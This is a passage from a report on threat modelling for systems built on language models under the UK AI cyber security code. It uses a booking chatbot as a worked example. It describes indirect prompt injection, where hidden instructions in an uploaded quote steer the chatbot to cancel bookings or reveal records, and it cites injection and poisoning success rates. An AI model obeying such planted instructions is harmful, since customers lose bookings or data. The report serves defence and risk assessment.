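For the first threat, the booking tool must take the customer's identity from the website's login and never from the model. An attacker then needs a stolen password or a flaw in the tool's software, so the attack takes more skill. The AI cyber security code all but requires this control, because under provision 2.6 Developers and System Operators shall give an AI system only the permissions it needs to function, and shall assess the risks of those permissions.

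The second control is stricter than the guide suggests. For a chatbot that books appointments, Sotiropoulos considers it enough that a person can cancel the action afterwards, because the impact is low to moderate. He reserves advance approval for riskier features, such as offering customers personalised packages. But customers can't reverse a cancellation they don't know about, so confirmation is worth the extra click. The page should show the change recorded by the booking system, not the model's description of it, which the hidden instructions could have altered. Provision 4.3 requires technical measures of this kind wherever an organisation relies on human oversight to control a risk.

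The third control works only if customers don't need to send images. If many of them photograph their quotes, the function isn't superfluous, and the company will have to manage the risk some other way.

### Cost and risk tolerance

Provision 3.1.3 lets System Operators weigh controls against cost and their corporate risk tolerance. A company should settle that tolerance before it scores any risks, because otherwise it can adjust the tolerance to fit the scores. The repair company might decide never to run a service with a critical risk, and to require a named director to approve any high risk.

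The company shouldn't base its spending on the ranking alone. Talbot gives the example of a leaking pipe in an office kitchen, which is a fairly low risk but so cheap to repair that the company should call a plumber. He also notes that one measure often reduces several risks. For example, limiting the booking tool to one customer's records also limits what hidden instructions in a quote or a visit note could reveal, so it is better value than its effect on any single threat would suggest.

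### Telling operators and users

Under provision 3.2, Developers shall tell System Operators about threats they cannot resolve, and operators shall pass the information on to users. The guide's example is a chatbot that summarises documents and may therefore be open to indirect prompt injection. Sotiropoulos says the operator should know this so that it can add checks on PDF files. For the fraud detector, the developer would warn the operator that some evasion will get through, so that the operator can watch for suspicious transaction patterns.

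The repair company is both Developer and System Operator for its chatbot, but it depends on what the model's provider discloses, which varies widely. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four developers for models available in mid-2026. Anthropic published prompt injection results for four kinds of use, some of which showed how attack success rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI published a single score for one kind of use, and Google published no injection results. Meta used a public benchmark of 97 tasks. Provision 3.2 recommends detailed descriptions of risks and their potential impacts, and provision 9.3 recommends that Developers share their test findings with System Operators, but neither is a requirement.

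Customers need a much shorter explanation. Beside the upload button, the company could warn them that text in a document may mislead the chatbot, and advise them to check any change to a booking on their account page. This would cover the risk, its likely effect and what to do about it, as the provision recommends.

### Assurance from suppliers

Provision 3.3 recommends that System Operators obtain assurance from outside parties responsible for AI security risks. Sotiropoulos suggests asking a model provider about model safety and secure data handling. He thinks a simple self-assessment checklist from each supplier is enough for a small organisation. Provision 2.7, however, requires a due diligence assessment of any external provider.

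A provider can easily tick every box on a checklist, so the repair company would learn more by asking how often injection succeeds against a chatbot that reads documents and uses tools, after how many attempts, and with which safeguards switched on. A large provider may not answer a small customer, in which case the company should assume that the model can be hijacked and rely on the limits it has placed on the booking tool.

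### The risk that remains

Provision 3.4 recommends continuous monitoring and warns that some risk will remain whatever controls an organisation applies. Prompt injection is the clearest example. In December 2025 the NCSC published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C, its technical director for platforms research. The article compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a field meant for ordinary data. It concludes that prompt injection may never be fully fixed in the way SQL injection can be, because a language model cannot keep instructions and data apart as a database can.

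The article recommends limiting the damage by giving a model no more privileges than the person whose text it is reading. When the text is a rival's quote, the model should have no privileges. Tags around outside text, like those in the Llama test, can make attacks harder but do not prevent them. If the remaining risk is too great for a system, David C says, it may not be a good use for a language model.

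Newer models have weakened the case for pessimism about prompt injection but not overturned it. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser test scenarios. In a more general test by Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. These large improvements could justify a lower likelihood score for a product that uses such a model. But a true success rate of about 2% could still produce no successes in 129 randomly sampled attacks, and real attackers choose whatever works best. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, agrees that training has made injection much harder. Discussing 6,000 failed attempts, he still advises against deploying a system where a successful attack could cause irreversible damage.

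For the repair company, the residual risk is probably tolerable because staff can rebook a cancelled visit. The risk would be harder to tolerate if the assistant could transfer a customer's savings, even with the same model and the same success rate. The NCSC has continued to stress limits on what AI can do. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the NCSC called for sandboxing, human oversight and tight access controls for AI agents.

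Monitoring can catch an attack while the attacker is still refining it. David C recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including all of the model's inputs and outputs, and investigating failed tool calls. If the chatbot repeatedly requests other customers' bookings, the booking tool will reject the requests, and those failures are a useful warning. In Sotiropoulos's example for provision 3.4, a company faces a wave of attacks that use emoticons and builds its own filters to detect and block them. Such filters may help for a while, but David C warns against relying on lists of known bad phrases, because attackers can keep rewording an instruction.

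### Reviewing after a change

Provision 3.1.1 requires fresh threat modelling when a setting is added or updated. Sotiropoulos gives examples of seemingly minor changes, such as a new feedback box on a chatbot or a different detection threshold in a fraud detector. The feedback box gives attackers another place to enter text, and the new threshold may let through payments that the detector used to stop.

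It is less clear whether the provision applies when a provider replaces the model behind a service and the customer changes nothing. Provision 7.3 helps because it requires organisations to re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use. The repair company should repeat its own injection tests whenever the provider announces a new version.

A change can also undermine a control that worked before. Suppose the company later lets the chatbot refund call-out fees. Prompt injection takes no more skill than it did, but the impact rises from 3 to perhaps 4, because the company could lose money it can't recover. The score rises from 12 to 16 but stays in the high band, so a team that looked only at the bands would see no change. But asking the customer to confirm the action would no longer help, because the customer may be the attacker. A member of staff would have to approve each refund.

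## Judging whether the work is good enough

Shostack's last question is whether the team did a good enough job. Suppose the repair company gives its finished threat model to an outside reviewer. The reviewer can check that the team considered every flow in the diagram, that each serious threat has a control, and that the booking tool actually refuses requests for other customers' records. But these checks don't show that the list of threats is complete, because nothing in the threat model would reveal a threat that nobody thought of.

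A year without incidents doesn't prove that the work is good enough. The controls may have worked, but perhaps nobody attacked, or someone did and the company never noticed.

To judge completeness, the reviewer needs something to compare the threat model with. *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025), a proposal for automating threat models of applications built on language models, reports that the field has no agreed benchmark for threat models and no established measures of their quality. This is a large part of the case for calling the practice immature. Researchers have to use something else for comparison instead, such as one of the public catalogues.

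### Three methods tried on one system

Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, searched for threat modelling methods that suit systems with generative AI. The search, in June 2025, returned 337 papers. The researchers cut these to 137 by reading titles and abstracts, and to eight by reading the full texts. They then applied three of the methods to a system at a small German firm:

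- The AI-as-a-Service framework gives STRIDE threats for groups of assets, such as data and models.
- ADMIn sorts attacks by whether they target datasets, models or inputs.
- ThreatFinderAI, a software tool, adds AI-specific parts such as prompts to the diagram and draws its threats from sources that include ATLAS and the OWASP AI Exchange.

The firm's system reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and writes market reports for them. It has 10 processes, 3 of which use language models, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 outside parties. The researchers analysed only the AI-aided processes and the data going in and out of them. They list four such processes at this stage. They then compared the results with the OWASP Top 10 for language model applications. One category did not apply to this system.

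| OWASP category | AI-as-a-Service | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Missed | Found | Found |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Found | Found | Found |
| Data and model poisoning | Found | Found | Found |
| Unbounded consumption (running up excessive computing) | Found | Found | Found |
| Supply chain | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Improper output handling (passing on output unchecked) | Missed | Missed | Missed |
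| Excessive agency | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| System prompt leakage (revealing standing instructions) | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Misinformation | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Total found, out of nine | 3 | 4 | 4 |

A team that used all three methods together would still have found only four categories, and the gaps are serious. With ADMIn or ThreatFinderAI, the repair company might have realised that a quote could contain hidden instructions but not asked what the booking tool would let those instructions do. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues trace the supply chain gap to the methods' diagrams and threat lists, which have no place for things like outside software libraries.

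The OWASP list is a convenient but crude measure, because a team that copied it out would score nine out of nine without learning anything about its own system. The scores also depend on interpretation. The AI-as-a-Service framework has no entry for data poisoning, but the researchers gave it credit because tampering covers much the same ground. They gave it no credit for prompt injection, although it includes evasion, which they describe as manipulating outside inputs to alter the model's behaviour. They acknowledge that their own reading may have affected the results.

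Seven members of the firm's development team then rated the methods, though none of them had applied any. They had read a report containing each method's results and its coverage of the OWASP list. ThreatFinderAI got the top ratings on all seven measures, which may partly reflect the scores they had just seen. All three methods got their lowest ratings for finding threats that arise from how people and the system interact.

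One developer called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and said the team would not have caught data leakage through cloud services on its own. This counts in favour of threat modelling, since a working team learned something useful even from an incomplete method. Developers also asked for templates, a short training session and a link to their ticketing system.

A study of one system can show that published methods leave large gaps on a real product, but not how often they do. A difference of one category is also no basis for choosing between the methods. The researchers didn't test plain STRIDE with a separate catalogue, the combination that Sotiropoulos recommends, or newer methods such as ASTRIDE and PHANTOM-B.

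### Attackers with too much access

Threat modellers learn about many attacks on AI from academic research, which doesn't always assume the kind of attackers that companies face. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry. It asked what outsiders could reach in their systems, then compared the answers with the assumptions in papers on six kinds of attack, including poisoning, evasion and membership inference. All six were possible in some deployed systems, but researchers often assumed the attacker had more access than was realistic.

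In 13 of 16 papers on poisoning, for example, the attacker altered 10–30% of the training data. Fewer than 11% of the practitioners took that share of their data from public sources, where an outsider might tamper with it. In most papers on evasion without inside knowledge of the model, the attacker needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Only 4.8% of the practitioners allowed a number in that range, while 36.5% allowed no queries and about 16% allowed an unlimited number.

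These figures are out of date. Grosse and colleagues ran the survey between April and July 2023, excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, and did not include prompt injection among the six attacks. Later research found that roughly 250 documents can poison models of very different sizes, so the share of the training data an attacker controls is a poor guide to how hard poisoning is. Prompt injection needs even less access, since the rival firm only has to email someone a quote. The complaint that researchers imagine overly powerful attackers is therefore much weaker for systems built on language models.

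The complaint about artificial test conditions still holds. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) reports that researchers still study models alone, while companies run them inside larger systems. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) reviews 34 studies related to AI agents that search the web and write reports. Of these, 55.9% used simulated or offline data and 32.4% used the real web. None tested a poisoning attack from start to finish on a commercial product of this kind. Fourteen evaluated defences, but hardly any tried attacks designed to beat the specific defence being tested. A company that relies on a control's success rate from such a study will probably overestimate the protection it gets.

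### Likelihood without incident data

The repair company scored likelihood by how hard each attack is, partly because nobody could tell it how often such attacks happen. For ordinary attacks, it could start from national figures such as those in DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), which estimates that 38% of UK businesses experienced phishing in the previous year. The survey's new section on AI covers adoption and security practices but gives no rate for attacks such as prompt injection.

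The AI Incident Database is the best-known public collection of AI failures. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reports that the database held 1,366 incidents in March 2026. These include discrimination, misinformation and other harms that involve no attack on an AI system. According to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 AI incidents, such databases depend on media coverage, so they miss unreported incidents and over-represent those involving large, English-speaking companies. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) adds that few people submit reports and that organisations have no standard way to share incident data.

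Better reporting would improve the count of incidents, but turning that count into a likelihood also requires knowing how many systems were exposed and for how long.

The government's evidence was thin when it drafted the code. A risk assessment commissioned by DSIT found 22 examples of attacks on AI, only a few of which had happened outside research. In DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024), 4% of the 35 firms that had outsourced the development of their AI reported a breach through it, which is only one or two firms.

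Impact is easier to estimate than likelihood. The repair company can find out exactly which records its booking tool can change, even though it can't find out how many people will try to misuse the tool. When a decision depends on a doubtful likelihood score, limiting the possible damage is safer than arguing about whether the score should be 2 or 3.

### Changing systems and competing methods

A threat model describes a system at one point in time. Jedrzejewski and colleagues want software to regenerate the threat model whenever a team adds a component, with people reviewing the result at their next session. Their early trial, which used ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo on a simple application, is too old and too small to show whether this would work now.

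The problem they describe is real, because catalogues grow and providers replace their models, but its size is unknown. The nearest evidence on how often organisations review their work concerns general cyber security policies. DSIT found that 77% of UK businesses with such a policy had created, updated or reviewed it in the past year, but only 23% had done so in the past three months. An annual review may be enough for password rules, but it is too infrequent for a chatbot that gains a new tool every few months.

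Reviewers also face a growing number of methods, two of which are called "STRIDE-AI". Mauri and Damiani's 2021 version starts with the assets used in machine learning, such as training data, and identifies how each could fail and which security property the failure would violate. The 2026 version by Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz is the one with the likelihood and impact scores. If a threat model cites "STRIDE-AI" without a reference, the reviewer can't tell from the name which method it follows.

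Researchers have seldom tested these methods against each other. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues found eight, of which six were evaluated with a case study, one with a proof of concept and one with a usability study. A case study shows that someone can apply a method, but not that it finds more threats than another method would.

A company can easily hire someone to produce a threat model but will struggle to tell whether it is good. The research firm Pye Tait surveyed 50 AI security providers for DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026). It found that 78% of them had a service with a primary aim of helping customers evaluate threats and manage risks, the highest figure for any of the code's principles. But Pye Tait concluded that secure AI development lacks the agreement on methods found in software security, with some providers inventing their own evaluation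 frameworks. Prices also vary widely. Providers said that 37% of their services cost a customer £50,000 or more a year and 35% cost nothing.

### Ordinary software has similar problems

It would be unfair to judge threat modelling for AI against an ideal that ordinary software teams don't reach either. For *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*, Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 security specialists at seven large organisations between August 2022 and February 2023. All valued threat modelling but disagreed on what it involved. Teams struggled to set the scope and to get documents describing their systems. Development teams usually handled the follow-up themselves, with no regular process.

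The organisations rarely made threat modelling compulsory, and many interviewees thought developers had to want to do it. One feared that under compliance requirements people would "just not write stuff down anymore". This is the best argument for DSIT's decision to drop the compulsory document on attackers' motives. Typical practice is probably worse than these interviews suggest, because the researchers found the organisations through the Dutch national cyber security centre and each had thousands of employees.

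Smaller projects are even less formal. For *Threat modeling is very formal, it's very technical, and also very hard*, Kaur, Powers and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 open-source developers and found that almost all looked for threats in an ad hoc way. The developers thought structured methods would take more effort for little benefit. An ad hoc approach may well be sensible for volunteers with no security specialist.

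STRIDE has known weaknesses on conventional systems too. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Scandariato and others, who found that STRIDE takes a lot of time and that analysts using it overlook threats. They also cite Mbaka and others (2025), who found that written descriptions of a system and its threats are sometimes more useful than data flow diagrams for checking an analysis. Many businesses also neglect supplier risks. In DSIT's breaches survey, only 15% of UK businesses had reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers, and only 30% had carried out any cyber security risk assessment.

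So "immature" is a fair description, but for fewer reasons than the list of failings suggests. Overlooked threats, missing documents and poor follow-up are problems for all software. The shortage of incident data and the lack of agreed methods are much worse for AI. These two groups of problems need different remedies. A better catalogue won't help a team that never acts on its findings, and a disciplined team still can't look up how often prompt injection succeeds against companies like its own. Researchers could separate the two causes by asking the same teams to model both an ordinary system and an AI system, but none of these studies did so.

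### What UK businesses do

DSIT's 2024 survey covered 350 businesses that were using AI or planning to. Of the 239 already using it, 40% had cyber security practices specifically for AI, 47% had none and 13% were unsure. Among businesses that had such practices or intended to, 29% did not know what these were or would be. The most common practice named, by 27%, was "firewalls for AI".

These figures probably make British businesses look better than they are. The survey deliberately over-represented medium and large firms. DSIT did not adjust the results for this, and warns that they do not represent businesses in general. Only 3% of the businesses called took part. Those that did were also unusually careful, since 59% had carried out a cyber security risk assessment, about twice the share in DSIT's broader 2023 survey.

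The newer breaches survey gives a better national picture. Interviewers spoke to 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025, after the code's publication. About 31% were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it. Of these, 24% had practices to manage the security risks of AI, 38% planned to introduce them within 12 months and 31% had no plans to. On these figures, only about 7% of UK businesses had both an interest in AI and security practices for it.

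The change from 40% to 24% doesn't show a decline, because the later survey has a more representative sample and its figure includes businesses that were only considering AI. Neither figure measures threat modelling. A business whose only rule was against pasting customer data into a chatbot could truthfully report a security practice for AI, so the share with a threat model is probably lower.

### Signs of a weak threat model

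A reviewer can't prove that a threat model is complete but can look for signs that it is poor:

- The document has no threats involving the model's provider, outside software libraries or bought-in data. All three methods in the email study missed the supply chain, so even a team that followed one of them carefully could have this gap.
- The team has identified prompt injection but has not recorded what each tool can read or change, or where the model's output goes next. Excessive agency and improper output handling were also among the categories that all three methods missed.
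- The threats don't specify what the attacker can reach or how many attempts are possible. Grosse and colleagues found that even specialists often get this wrong.
- A likelihood score has no reason beside it, or rests on a count of news reports. The incident databases can show that an attack is possible, but not how common it is.
- The document has no date, model version or catalogue release, or it is older than the latest change to the system's tools.
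- The team names a method without a reference, as with the two versions of STRIDE-AI.
- There is a diagram and a table of labels but no written account of how the system works or how each attack would unfold. Mbaka's results suggest that a reviewer may need the written account more than the diagram.
- Nobody is responsible for a control, or the staff who run the system can't explain what it does. "Firewalls for AI" would be a good entry to ask about.
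- The latest penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break in, found threats that the team had already listed. Those interviewed in the Netherlands said that such tests often bring up problems that teams never fixed.
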